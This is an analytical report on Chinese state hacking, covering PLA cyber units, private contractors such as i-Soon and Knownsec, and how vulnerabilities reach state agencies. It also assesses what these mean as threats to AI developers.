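A few threat groups are still publicly linked to particular military units. In 2015 the security firm ThreatConnect and a partner linked Naikon, a group that spied on Southeast Asian governments, to Unit 78020 in Kunming. In 2021 Recorded Future linked RedFoxtrot, whose victims were mainly in Central and South Asia, to Unit 69010 in Urumqi. The same year, Japanese police said that the group Tick had probably attacked about 200 Japanese companies and research bodies, including the national space agency, on behalf of Unit 61419 in Qingdao.

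In all three cases, the targets are roughly in the area an old regional reconnaissance bureau would have monitored. Most of these links were each made by a single firm or police force, and all predate the 2024 reorganization. The units may since have changed their numbers, tools or tasks.

The regional organization seems to have survived. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation*, a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, lists a technical reconnaissance base for each of the PLA's five theater commands, the regional headquarters that would direct a war. But the bases belong to the Cyberspace Force. As Wuthnow points out, the Eastern Theater commander, who would lead a war over Taiwan, does not command the cyber units he would need. The Central Military Commission would have to decide how many to give him and how many to keep for other crises.

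### What the Cyberspace Force is for

The Cyberspace Force is responsible for cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations, according to the Department of War. In peacetime, this mostly means collecting military intelligence and getting into networks that might matter in a war.

In a conflict over Taiwan, the department expects China to start by attacking the systems that American forces use to communicate, track targets and move supplies. It also expects attacks on civilian targets of political or economic importance. The purpose would be to slow the American response and weaken public support for joining the war. The department judges that China could cause at least local and temporary damage, for example by disrupting a natural gas pipeline for days or weeks.

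The department's evidence does not show how much of this capacity belongs to the PLA. Its pages on military cyber developments cover both the infrastructure intrusions known as Volt Typhoon, which Costello and McReynolds describe as suspected PLA work, and Salt Typhoon, which the department attributes to a Chinese cybersecurity firm.

In late 2024, the Cyberspace Force recruited specialist officers directly from leading Chinese universities and from foreign universities ranked in the top 200, according to the Takshashila Institution. It wanted skills such as computer science and cryptography, and it turned away people with online or adult-education degrees. The force also has its own university, with schools of cryptography and cyberspace security. But civilian employers often pay more, and the Takshashila study cites a Chinese training school's warning that a closed military environment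 could fall behind technically.

### What the purges have done to readiness

Since mid-2023 Xi has been removing senior officers in what The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls the country's biggest military purge in half a century. *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the national legislature expelled six more senior officers in June 2026, including General Xu Xueqiang of the department that develops the PLA's equipment. In August China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission. That left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

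These removals complicate supervision of the Cyberspace Force in particular. Wuthnow had already warned that breaking up the Strategic Support Force gave the commission more organizations to supervise, even though Xi runs it only part-time and its members lacked technical expertise. He expected the Joint Staff Department, which Liu had led, to do most of the supervising.

Xi is filling some of the vacancies. By November 2026, observers had identified new theater commanders from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

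The Department of War judged in December 2025 that the PLA's cyber forces were probably still dealing with organizational problems from the 2024 breakup. It also said that the PLA lacks combat experience and has not fully worked cyber operations into its plans for joint warfare. During a large exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, Chinese hackers reportedly failed to get into the Taiwanese military's internet systems. The department expects the purges to cause some short-term disruption, but thinks the PLA could become more capable if Xi removes the conditions that let corruption spread.

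Most of these weaknesses would matter mainly in a large war, when cyber units would have to coordinate their timing with ships and missiles. Espionage needs much less coordination. A team that already has access to a company's network can keep copying files despite investigations of its generals and corruption in weapons procurement. Nervous commanders might approve fewer risky operations, or they might approve more to prove their loyalty. No public evidence shows that military hacking has fallen since 2023, but so little hacking is attributed to the PLA that outsiders could easily miss a decline.

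### Whether an AI company is a natural military target

The PLA has good reasons to want advanced AI. Its planners expect the next revolution in warfare to come from AI and related technologies. The Department of War says language models could help a military write code for cyber operations and support commanders' decisions. The department also lists AI among the technologies China sought through espionage in 2024.

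But the PLA does not have to steal the technology itself. According to the department, the intelligence services do much of this collecting through private companies and individuals. The armed forces can then benefit through "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technology between civilian organizations and the military. If the MSS stole a model's weights, a Chinese AI company would probably be better placed than a military unit to run and adapt the model, and the PLA could get what it needed from that company.

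An AI company that supplies the American armed forces is a more obvious military target than a purely commercial one, because its models may become part of the systems that the PLA plans to disrupt. In a war, even a commercial developer's data centers might count as economically important civilian targets. Attackers would then want to shut the data centers down, and measures that protect model weights from theft would do little to stop them.

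In peacetime, the MSS is more likely than the PLA to steal from a developer without defense contracts. But the PLA might do so too, since its hackers allegedly went after a solar panel maker and a credit reporting company, neither an obvious military target.

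## Private companies that hack for the state

A Chinese agency that wants a foreign company's secrets can pay a private company to steal them. The US Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* against ten people connected with the Shanghai company i-Soon alleges that the MSS and the police use "an extensive network of private companies and contractors", partly to hide their own role. Outsiders get their closest view of this market from leaked i-Soon files and others that seem to come from Knownsec, a better-known company, though neither company is necessarily typical.

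### Contractors, fronts, suppliers and criminals

A contractor is an independent business that sells intrusions, stolen data, tools or support to state agencies. It has to find customers and pay wages, and it can go broke. A front company looks similar on paper, but an agency set it up or controls it. Some of a front's staff may do ordinary work. Risky Business, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Hainan Xiandun, the front that prosecutors tied to the Hainan State Security Department, provided translation services for its hackers.

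RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*, a commentary by Eugenio Benincasa, distinguishes front companies from real ones by how much real business they do. Fronts often do very little, while real companies seek profits and can grow. Integrity Tech, which analysts link to state hacking, has about a fifth of China's market for cybersecurity training. Benincasa argues that working through real companies gives the state better-resourced and more inventive hackers than fronts would.

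A tool supplier sells software or data, and the customer carries out the break-in. A criminal who also works for the state steals for himself and does jobs for an agency, perhaps in return for protection.

One company can fit several of these descriptions. i-Soon broke into networks itself and also sold hacking software to the police. QTFY, a group officials named in August 2026, may have done the same. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as offering hacking services to the Chinese government and others. The Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains belonging to two QTFY platforms, QScan and QTRouter.

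### Chengdu 404

Chengdu 404, a company in the capital of Sichuan province, is hard to classify as either a state contractor or a criminal business. In September 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against three of its executives over intrusions that security firms attribute to the threat group APT41. The prosecutors also accused the men of using ransomware and hijacking victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests a profit motive. One of the three had allegedly boasted that he was close to the MSS and would be safe unless something very big happened.

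Prosecutors announced related charges against Tan Dailin, whom they accused of breaking into video game companies to steal virtual goods. Benincasa counts Tan among the hackers who moved from online forums to front companies that spied for Chinese security agencies.

Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, says the American charges described Chengdu 404 as a facade for more than a decade of APT41's intrusions. But a company can be a facade for its own employees' hacking without being controlled by an agency, and Chengdu 404 behaved like a real business. It sued i-Soon over a software development contract, and i-Soon was late in paying it about $140,000. SentinelLABS says Chengdu 404 had steady work and several offices, and calls it both i-Soon's main contractor and its competitor. An agency could have its front company sue someone to keep up appearances, but a real commercial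 dispute seems a simpler explanation.

Chengdu 404 was therefore most likely a contractor whose people also committed crimes for profit. It is unclear whether anyone at the MSS approved of the crimes. Even companies that interest no agency are at risk from such contractors, because hackers who steal for money choose their own victims and may later offer the access to the state.

The charges do not seem to have frightened others in the business. In a leaked chat, an i-Soon executive asked whether his company had important dealings with Chengdu 404. Another executive replied that it did not, but that the accused men were on "the governing board of the drinking committee", and the two joked about making them drink 41 shots of liquor.

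### The i-Soon files

On 16 February 2024 someone posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, also called Anxun, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), reports that they include chat messages, staff lists, contract records, product descriptions, lists of operations and targets, and screenshots of what appears to be stolen data. The files are probably genuine. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry*.

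i-Soon's public business was network defense and training. Its chief executive, Wu Haibo, had been an early member of Green Army, a group of patriotic hackers that formed in 1997. In 2021 the Sichuan provincial government put i-Soon on a list of its top 30 information security companies.

In a sales presentation from the leak, i-Soon advertises hacking teams of more than 70 people, including a research team, three "penetration" teams and a support team. The client first chose the target and goals. If the target was valuable and well defended, i-Soon offered to research its security beforehand. The company then assembled a team, picked or wrote the tools, collected the data, and helped the client afterwards. This description comes from marketing material, but the BfV says the contract records and target lists confirm the general method.

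Most of i-Soon's contracts were with branches of the police. A few were with the MSS, and one client was a military branch in Yunnan province. Dakota Cary of SentinelLABS told The Record that the police are less likely than other agencies to have hackers of their own. i-Soon often worked for other security companies instead of dealing with an agency directly.

Cary found that the company appeared to have broken into at least 14 governments, as well as universities and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. The apparent targets include agencies in India, Taiwan, Vietnam, Nigeria and Rwanda, and two academics connected with Sciences Po, a French university. One of the academics, who ran a campus in Le Havre, told The Record he had no idea why anyone would hack him.

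i-Soon's products included malware for controlling Windows computers, iPhones and Android phones remotely. The Android version could collect messages from popular Chinese messaging apps, so it was useful for surveillance inside China as well as abroad. One product looked like a phone charger but sent data from the victim's network back to the hackers. To win contracts in Xinjiang and Tibet, i-Soon boasted of breaking into targets in Pakistan and Afghanistan that it linked to terrorism.

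The BfV also found log files from hacked telecom companies in Asia, and The Record describes a full database of call logs from Kyrgyzstan. Call logs record who phoned whom and when, so an intelligence service can use them to work out a person's contacts without listening to any calls. But Krebs on Security says the leak contains only documents describing what the hackers obtained, not the raw stolen data, so it is hard to tell how complete i-Soon's telecom collection was.

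The company appears to have earned about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and much less for other jobs. Cary called that "pretty damn cheap" and took it as a sign of weak security at the ministry and of the large number of sellers and buyers. The staff complained about low pay and long hours, and some told their bosses how much they had just lost gambling on their phones at work. One employee reported hacking a university that he mistakenly thought was on the client's list.

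i-Soon also had trouble hiring qualified people. It looked for recruits at local universities and through hacking contests. When it lacked a way in, it seems to have looked for stolen passwords on the black market, and in one chat employees discuss the rising price of login details for FBI networks.

After the leak, the Chinese government classified data about its contracts as a state secret. That makes another leak riskier for whoever is responsible, and researchers may find fewer contract records.

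### The American charges

In March 2025, American prosecutors released the indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two police officers for alleged hacking from about 2016 to 2023. All ten were still at large, according to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

Prosecutors say i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or police bureaus across at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It allegedly charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into, and more for analyzing the contents. At times it had over 100 employees. Its revenue in 2021 was in the tens of millions of dollars, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025.

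Even at the top price, i-Soon would have had to sell about 270 mailboxes to earn $20 million, so it probably made much of its money from software, training and other services.

The indictment describes ten American targets, counting the Commerce Department and its trade agency as one:

| Target | When | Who asked for it | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party | 2016–2017 | Police | Website offline for a time; theft of executives' emails |
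| Dissident living in the United States | 2017–2019 | Police | Access to his and associates' accounts |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 2017 | Not stated | Failure |
| Second New York newspaper | 2018 | Police took part | Access to one employee's email |
| Commerce Department and its trade agency | 2018 | Not stated | Failure |
| Human rights group in Texas | 2018–2020 | Police | No success alleged |
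| News service funded by the US government | 2019 and 2022 | Not stated | Theft of emails |
| State research university | 2020 | Not stated | Access to at least 21 accounts |
| Religious organization | Before 2022, then 2022–2023 | Unclear; i-Soon offered access for sale | Access to about 200 email addresses |
| New York State Assembly | 2022 | Apparently nobody | Access to at least one email account |

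i-Soon allegedly got into seven of the ten. Because indictments are selective, this is not a reliable success rate. The two federal targets both held out. In the Defense Intelligence Agency case, i-Soon sent more than a hundred accounts emails that linked to a fake login page. A similar attempt on about 63 Commerce Department accounts failed partly because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. i-Soon advertised tools that could sometimes get around this protection, but the man who attacked the Commerce Department had left the company by then and may not have had them.

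Under the company's written rules, employees were not to send such emails in batches and had to chat with the target before sending a link. The mass mailing to the Defense Intelligence Agency looks like a clear violation.

### Commission and speculation

i-Soon worked in two ways. On commission, an agency named a target and i-Soon tried to break in. In September 2017, for example, a police officer allegedly asked the company to find out who in China had been reading the New York newspaper's website. i-Soon already had the site's data from an earlier break-in, and it sold the police a spreadsheet of the readers' internet addresses.

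When hackers worked on speculation, they broke in before they had a buyer. After getting into the New York State Assembly's email, i-Soon allegedly offered the contents to several MSS branches. It tried to interest them with a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative.

Because hackers steal data on speculation, a company can be a target even if no agency has asked for its data. A hacker needs only to guess that one of several dozen bureaus might buy it. Access can also create interest. When i-Soon offered the religious organization's mailboxes to the MSS and the police, at least one agency responded with further interest and direction, according to the prosecutors. An AI developer's mailboxes would presumably be easier to sell than a state legislature's.

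But speculative hackers lose their own time and money when they fail, so they have good reason to prefer easy targets. They also cannot count on a sale. In the leaked chats, employees discuss material about NATO's secretary general that a client did not want. One of them suggested lowering the price because he was running low on money. Such a hacker might well try an AI company's staff email or a small supplier with poor security, but is much less likely to spend a year trying to reach closely guarded model weights without a customer.

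A commission changes this calculation because the agency pays for the company's time and failed attempts. The agency may also supply tools or information that the company could not get by itself. Most of the danger to a well-defended developer therefore comes from commissioned work, while speculative hacking mainly threatens the easier targets around the developer. A speculative break-in can also lead to a commission if it yields enough to persuade an agency to pay for the rest.

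There is little evidence that private hacking contractors target AI firms. i-Soon's known victims were mostly governments, critics of the Party, news organizations and religious groups, and the indictment describes no theft from a technology company. Its customers were largely police forces, which would have had little use for a language model's weights.

### Knownsec

Knownsec is a well-established security company in Beijing that sells defensive services. Leaked files seem to show that it also developed surveillance and intrusion tools for the Chinese state. According to *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak*, a summary by the threat intelligence company KELA, the leak dates from late October 2025 and contains more than 12,000 files.

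Few people have seen most of the files, which soon disappeared from GitHub. Only one of the people who had downloaded them shared a sample, of 65 documents. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) relies on images of those 65, about half a percent of the total. KELA says it analyzed the full set, and DomainTools reports that another security company, Resecurity, did too. Most other outsiders have to rely on what these three companies say, and all three sell information about cyber threats.

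The sample describes three systems that would work together. The first is ZoomEye, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Every seven to ten days, it scans the whole range of IPv4 addresses, the older and still widely used kind. It compares the responses with more than 40,000 known patterns and can often identify the type of firewall or server at an address and the software version it runs. ZoomEye is also a public product, and similar search engines exist elsewhere.

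Knownsec's target library also names the owners of the systems it lists. It covers 24,241 organizations, about 379 million IPv4 addresses (nearly 9% of all possible ones) and about 3.5 million domains, sorted by sector and by 26 regions. Entries in the sample include firewalls at Taiwanese banks and equipment belonging to Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest phone company.

The last system is a store of personal data from earlier breaches, such as Taiwanese Yahoo passwords and Indian Facebook records. Combining these sources, which analysts call data fusion, would let an attacker trace an exposed machine to the organization that owns it, then find an employee whose old password might still work. DomainTools also describes GhostX, a set of tools for stealing passwords and taking over browsers, and Un-Mail, which copies the contents of webmail accounts.

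DomainTools concludes that Knownsec is a "core node" in China's cyber state. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 65 documents, some of which are product manuals and internal briefings. They are decent evidence of what the company was building and whom it wanted to sell to, but much weaker evidence of how well the tools worked or how often anyone used them against foreigners. The presence of a machine's address in the library also doesn't mean the machine was hacked.

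The scanning matters more to an AI developer than the library does. A hacker who searches every IPv4 address for a vulnerable type of firewall will find the developer's, even if no agency has asked about the company. Searching takes little effort once the scan exists, which makes speculative hacking easier. The scan would not reveal machines cut off from the internet.

### The companies behind Salt Typhoon

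The NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a thirteen-country advisory, links Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telecoms and other networks to at least three Chinese companies. It says the companies provide cyber products and services to several units of the PLA and the MSS. This wording leaves open whether the companies' own employees broke into the networks.

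DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) classifies each company differently. It lists Sichuan Juxinhe as a likely MSS front because the company had little visible business but held 15 software copyrights, which it may have registered for a division of the ministry. Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong, founded in 2021, has some features of a front, but it also recruited staff, held patents and offered ordinary security testing. Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie looks more like a genuine contractor. Its products include software for controlling routers and monitoring network traffic, which would be useful for defending a telecom network or spying on one.

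The United States had already sanctioned Juxinhe in January 2025, according to The Record. Kharon, a company that researches corporate ownership, reports that the Treasury cited Juxinhe's "strong ties" to the MSS. The phrase could also describe a contractor, so it does not show whether the ministry controls Juxinhe.

At least two of the three companies are connected. Kharon found that Yu Yang was the legal representative of Huanyu Tianqiong until December 2021 and then became the controlling shareholder of Zhixin Ruijie, with a 50% stake. A 2022 job advertisement said Zhixin Ruijie mainly served the government and the military. According to Bitter Winter, its website later disappeared, and researchers at Natto Thoughts had to trace it through old registration records.

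DomainTools also claims that Salt Typhoon used infrastructure managed by i-Soon. Its cited evidence includes the FBI notice and American charges against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Those documents connect Zhou with i-Soon, but Salt Typhoon is not among the nine group names in the FBI notice. The claim may be right, but it needs better evidence.

Salt Typhoon's methods were less advanced than its results might suggest. The advisory says the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use zero-days. The British NCSC's announcement, *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*, adds that prompt updates could have prevented such attacks. But the agencies also say that how the hackers got in is a "critical information gap", so some of the unexplained cases could have involved zero-days.

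### How good the better firms might be

SentinelLABS places i-Soon in the lowest tier, Chengdu 404 a step higher, and the people the state trusts most, such as Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, at the top. The BfV is somewhat more respectful of i-Soon, describing it as a medium-sized company that could still run numerous operations at once. Both assessments can be right, because a company with mediocre hackers can do a lot of damage if enough of its targets have poor security.

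i-Soon is probably worse than the average contractor. Cary and Mei Danowski, who writes for Natto Thoughts, both think that an unhappy employee leaked the files. If so, the low pay and poor management that made i-Soon weak also made a leak more likely, and a company that treats its people well would tend to stay out of view. Knownsec is a partial counterexample, since it was a leading company and its files got out too.

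The best evidence that some contractors are more skilled is their past operations. Xu and Zhang allegedly took part in the Hafnium campaign, which used four zero-days in Microsoft Exchange. Headcount is evidently a poor guide to a company's skill. Zhang's employer, Shanghai Firetech, paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees, though a subsidiary in Chongqing was probably bigger.

However, SentinelLABS raises the possibility that the MSS's Shanghai bureau obtained the Exchange flaws itself and passed them to the contractors. If so, the two men might have achieved much less as independent hackers, and even a modest company might accomplish a lot if the ministry equipped it.

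The gap between more and less capable companies is also smaller than a ranking makes it look, because people and access move between them. Danowski says the firms constantly poach each other's employees and tools. Zhou allegedly used i-Soon to sell the work of Yin, whom prosecutors link to a much more capable group. i-Soon's operations chief allegedly sold mailboxes from Taiwan's foreign ministry to the MSS in 2018. Those mailboxes came from a "close associate" of the company.

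The unseen firms probably can't breach every target. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that QTFY's victims included the US Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later it changed the text to say that these bodies had been targets, and that the hackers had breached only some of the organizations they targeted, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026).

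An AI developer should probably treat i-Soon as an example of what an ordinary contractor can do. Such a company could get into the email of staff with weak login protection, and it might do so without being asked. A small contractor with zero-days from the MSS and a definite order could go much further. The leaks and indictments don't show whether it could reach well-guarded model weights, since none of the break-ins they describe was against a comparable target.

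## How the state obtains software vulnerabilities

The MSS has several ways to get zero-days that it might give to contractors. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The MSS also signs up security firms that promise it a yearly supply of vulnerabilities, and state agencies can draw on hacking contests, brokers and their own researchers. At least one contest entry was later used in a spying campaign, but it is unclear how often that happens.

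A newly found flaw can't be used until someone writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, ideally without alerting the victim. For a widely used product, this can take six to eighteen months of full-time work, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Attacking modern phones and business systems often requires a chain of several exploits.

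A software maker may fix a flaw before an exploit for it is ready. *Sleight of hand*, an earlier Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), cites a Mandiant estimate that in 2018 and 2019 only about nine days passed between the report of a flaw and the release of a fix. An agency that wants working exploits therefore needs a steady supply of new flaws.

### The 2021 rules, step by step

The MPS, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and China's internet regulator jointly wrote the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. They issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021).

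If a researcher in China finds a flaw in a foreign company's firewall, Article 6 of the rules, as HackerOne quotes it, "encourages" but does not require him to tell the maker. He may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw. He must wait for a fix before publishing anything about it, unless the maker and the industry ministry agree otherwise. The maker is the only party abroad he may tell, according to Hi-Network's *China's new vulnerability disclosure rules go into effect*.

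If someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker, Article 7 requires a maker that does business in China to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso think companies must also report flaws in products they merely use. A recent legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, likewise applies the deadline to network operators. The government has acted on a broad reading at least once, in December 2021, when regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, widely used logging software that Alibaba does not make.

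The industry ministry must then share the report with the police and with CNCERT, a national center that responds to cyberattacks. The police do some hacking, so under the rules one agency that could use the flaw learns of it. The rules do not name the MSS as a recipient.

The MSS can still get the report through CNCERT, which runs a vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organizations to help them protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing branch of CNITSEC, the MSS's product-testing center. Another is Topsec, a military contractor that researchers have linked to the breach of the American health insurer Anthem. *AI, Zero-Days, and the US-China Cyber Arms Race* (Simonovich, 2026), a blog post for a security vendor, describes a shorter route in which reports go from the industry ministry directly into the MSS's own database, but Cary and Del Rosso's reading of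 the rules does not support this.

Chinese law establishes the duty to report vulnerabilities and the first round of sharing, and CNCERT's sharing with an MSS office is documented. It is an inference that the MSS gets particular flaws this way before makers fix them, and a further inference that its hackers use them. Nobody outside China has publicly traced a flaw from the initial report to its use by MSS hackers.

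The timing also limits what the MSS could do with these reports. If a maker reports a flaw after two days and fixes it after nine, the government has at most a week's head start, which is far too short to build a difficult exploit. A week could be enough for an easy flaw, and the head start grows if the maker is slow. Many customers also take a long time to install fixes. Edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, are good targets when time is short. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, reports that common flaws in business appliances can give attackers reliable control without a complicated exploit.

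Some reports seem not to reach the makers of the affected products. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published only ten. Some drop was likely because CNCERT now has to wait for a fix before publishing. But Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the industry ministry had told the makers, they would have fixed the flaws, which would then have appeared in the database. At least one foreign company that reports its own flaws to the ministry said it had heard nothing from the ministry about flaws that others had found in its products. Researchers may also have become less willing to report flaws, which would produce the same drop even if no reports were withheld from the makers.

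The rules could also help defenders, because Chinese security firms that see the reports can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm how many reports the firms see.

### The MSS's own suppliers

The MSS runs its own vulnerability database, CNNVD, so it does not have to rely on the industry ministry. Private companies can join CNNVD as "technical support units" if they promise to supply it with flaws. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also warn CNNVD about at least ten critical flaws it sees hackers exploiting.

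The number of these companies grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the companies together employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. That is an average of about 13 flaws per company, of which less than one is critical. The flaw totals are what the companies are required to deliver, and no outsider has counted what they actually deliver. Some of the flaws will be in Chinese products or in software that no foreign target uses.

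In return, the companies receive cash, certificates, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. For a security company that sells mostly to the state, the contracts may well be worth more than the cash.

### Hacking contests

In 2014 Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own, an international contest for breaking into commercial software. By 2017 they won nearly 80%, according to *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024), which summarizes research by Eugenio Benincasa. Organizers of such contests report the flaws to the software's makers, so each Chinese victory made a product safer and deprived the state of a possible tool. Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, said in 2017 that vulnerabilities were a strategic resource and should stay in China.

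The police ministry stopped researchers from traveling to foreign contests that year. A 2018 regulation made the ban more formal and required that flaws found at domestic contests go to the police and other relevant departments. Chaitin, a Beijing company, told a newspaper it would prioritize submitting flaws to CNNVD instead of competing abroad.

The Tianfu Cup, first held in Chengdu in November 2018, was China's replacement for foreign hacking contests. Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*, which summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that Qixun Zhao of 360 won the top prize of $200,000 for taking control of a fully updated iPhone through its Safari browser. Hackers then used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, by infecting websites they visited. Apple said the attacks lasted about two months.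 Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) notes that this period ran from just after the contest until Apple released its fix.

American officials also concluded that the exploit came from the contest. This is the best public case of a flaw going from a known Chinese researcher to state hackers, although it is less clear who passed it on. Staff at the contractor i-Soon believed that provincial security agencies received Tianfu exploits and gave them to contractors, but they may have been repeating industry gossip.

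Uren knows of only two cases in which Chinese hackers used a flaw soon after someone demonstrated it at a contest or conference. The targets were Uyghurs and Hong Kong democracy groups, which are priorities for police and counterintelligence, rather than companies with valuable technology.

The contests have since become more secretive. The Tianfu Cup paid $1.9 million in 2021, skipped a year, and returned in 2023 with a focus on Chinese products. After another break, it took place on 29 and 30 January 2026, now under the MPS, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. It had a new track for using AI to find flaws, and its targets included the iPhone 17. Its website went offline afterwards. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the prizes came to only about $140,000. Zhao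 alone won more than that in 2018. Researchers who cannot compete abroad may accept less, or the best of them may now have better-paying customers.

The Matrix Cup, a newer contest, offered $2.75 million in prizes in 2024, nearly twice as much as Pwn2Own. Its organizers published almost nothing about the exploits contestants showed.

A few people do much of the best work. Yuki Chen submitted 68% of the flaws that one of 360's teams reported to Microsoft. After he moved to Cyber Kunlun in 2020, 360's contributions fell and Cyber Kunlun's surged. Fewer people may therefore be able to break into the best-protected products than the long list of CNNVD suppliers suggests. *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa 2024) makes a similar argument about China's hacking program as a whole.

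Uren says individual Chinese researchers have told his newsletter that they want to improve global security. The reporting rules let the government collect their discoveries whatever their motives.

### Brokers, in-house research and the American comparison

Some vulnerabilities come from abroad. In 2021, the United States blacklisted COSEINC, a Singaporean research company. DeSombre Bernsen believes this was probably because it sold exploits to the Chinese government. The company's founder had said publicly that he would have no problem with such a sale.

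Chinese hackers may also steal source code and search it for flaws themselves. In 2025 the group using BRICKSTORM malware targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Charrier and colleagues warn that the hackers could find new flaws in such code and use them against the companies' customers.

The agencies' own researchers are the hardest source to assess. China specialists told DeSombre Bernsen that the government handles its most sensitive matters in-house, so outsiders may know the least about the best exploits.

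Her study compares how China and the United States buy exploits and other hacking tools:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Large defense contractors, small research firms and brokers | Big technology and security companies, and smaller firms they fund or hire |
| What suppliers provide | Mostly tools | Tools, stolen data and complete intrusions |
| Contracts | Slow, and favorable to large contractors | Faster, with even city agencies buying directly |
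| What buyers care about most | Stealth, accuracy and trust | Access |

The American system is expensive because a flaw may pass through several brokers. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the government might end up paying $750,000 to $1 million for it. She says the Chinese government deliberately keeps prices low. This is plausible because few Chinese sellers can legally look for a better offer abroad, but low prices also give talented people a reason to leave the business.

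She interviewed about thirty people, mostly from the American and allied security world, and many of them would gain if Washington spent more on exploits. She acknowledges that her findings are probably only part of the truth. The study is better evidence of American frustrations than of how well China's exploit buying works.

The US government also keeps some software flaws secret. In 2023 it told vendors about 39 zero-days, and the number it held back is classified, according to Simonovich. But US law does not require researchers or companies to report the flaws they find to the government.

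Stealthy exploits of the kind American buyers pay for would be more useful against a closely monitored AI developer than a large supply of cheaper ones, because a crude exploit may set off an alarm. China may also have stealthy exploits, but they probably don't come from its cheap contractors.

### Evidence that the flaws reach hackers

The oldest statistical evidence comes from the vulnerability database CNNVD. In 2017 Recorded Future found that CNNVD was publishing some severe flaws late, and concluded that the MSS was probably holding them back for its hackers to use. Slow staff are an unlikely explanation, because Recorded Future had already found that CNNVD was faster overall than its American equivalent. The company later reported that CNNVD had altered its data to hide the pattern. The test is hard to repeat because CNNVD now publishes only flaws that are already public elsewhere.

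It is less clear how Chinese hackers obtained the flaws they used in the 2021 Exchange attacks. A Taiwanese researcher known as Orange Tsai reported one of them to Microsoft two days after the hackers had begun exploiting it. Either the two sides found the flaw independently, which is increasingly common, or a Chinese group somehow got it from him. The attacks began months before the reporting rules took effect, so the flaws cannot have come from reports made under those rules.

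The SharePoint attacks of 2025 raised similar suspicions. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a way into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at Pwn2Own in May. Microsoft released its first fixes on 8 July, but it says attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws by the 7th. It later identified two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China among the attackers. The first fixes were incomplete, and attacks spread until Microsoft released emergency updates about two weeks later.

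The attack came one day before the fix, which raised suspicion of a leak from a program in which Microsoft warns security companies about important flaws shortly before fixing them, so that they can protect their customers. Some members are Chinese. Microsoft investigated a possible leak and in August stopped giving some Chinese members sample attack code. A Chinese member might have passed on the warning voluntarily, or because it felt that the two-day rule required it. But the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, since the contest in May had made it public that SharePoint was vulnerable.

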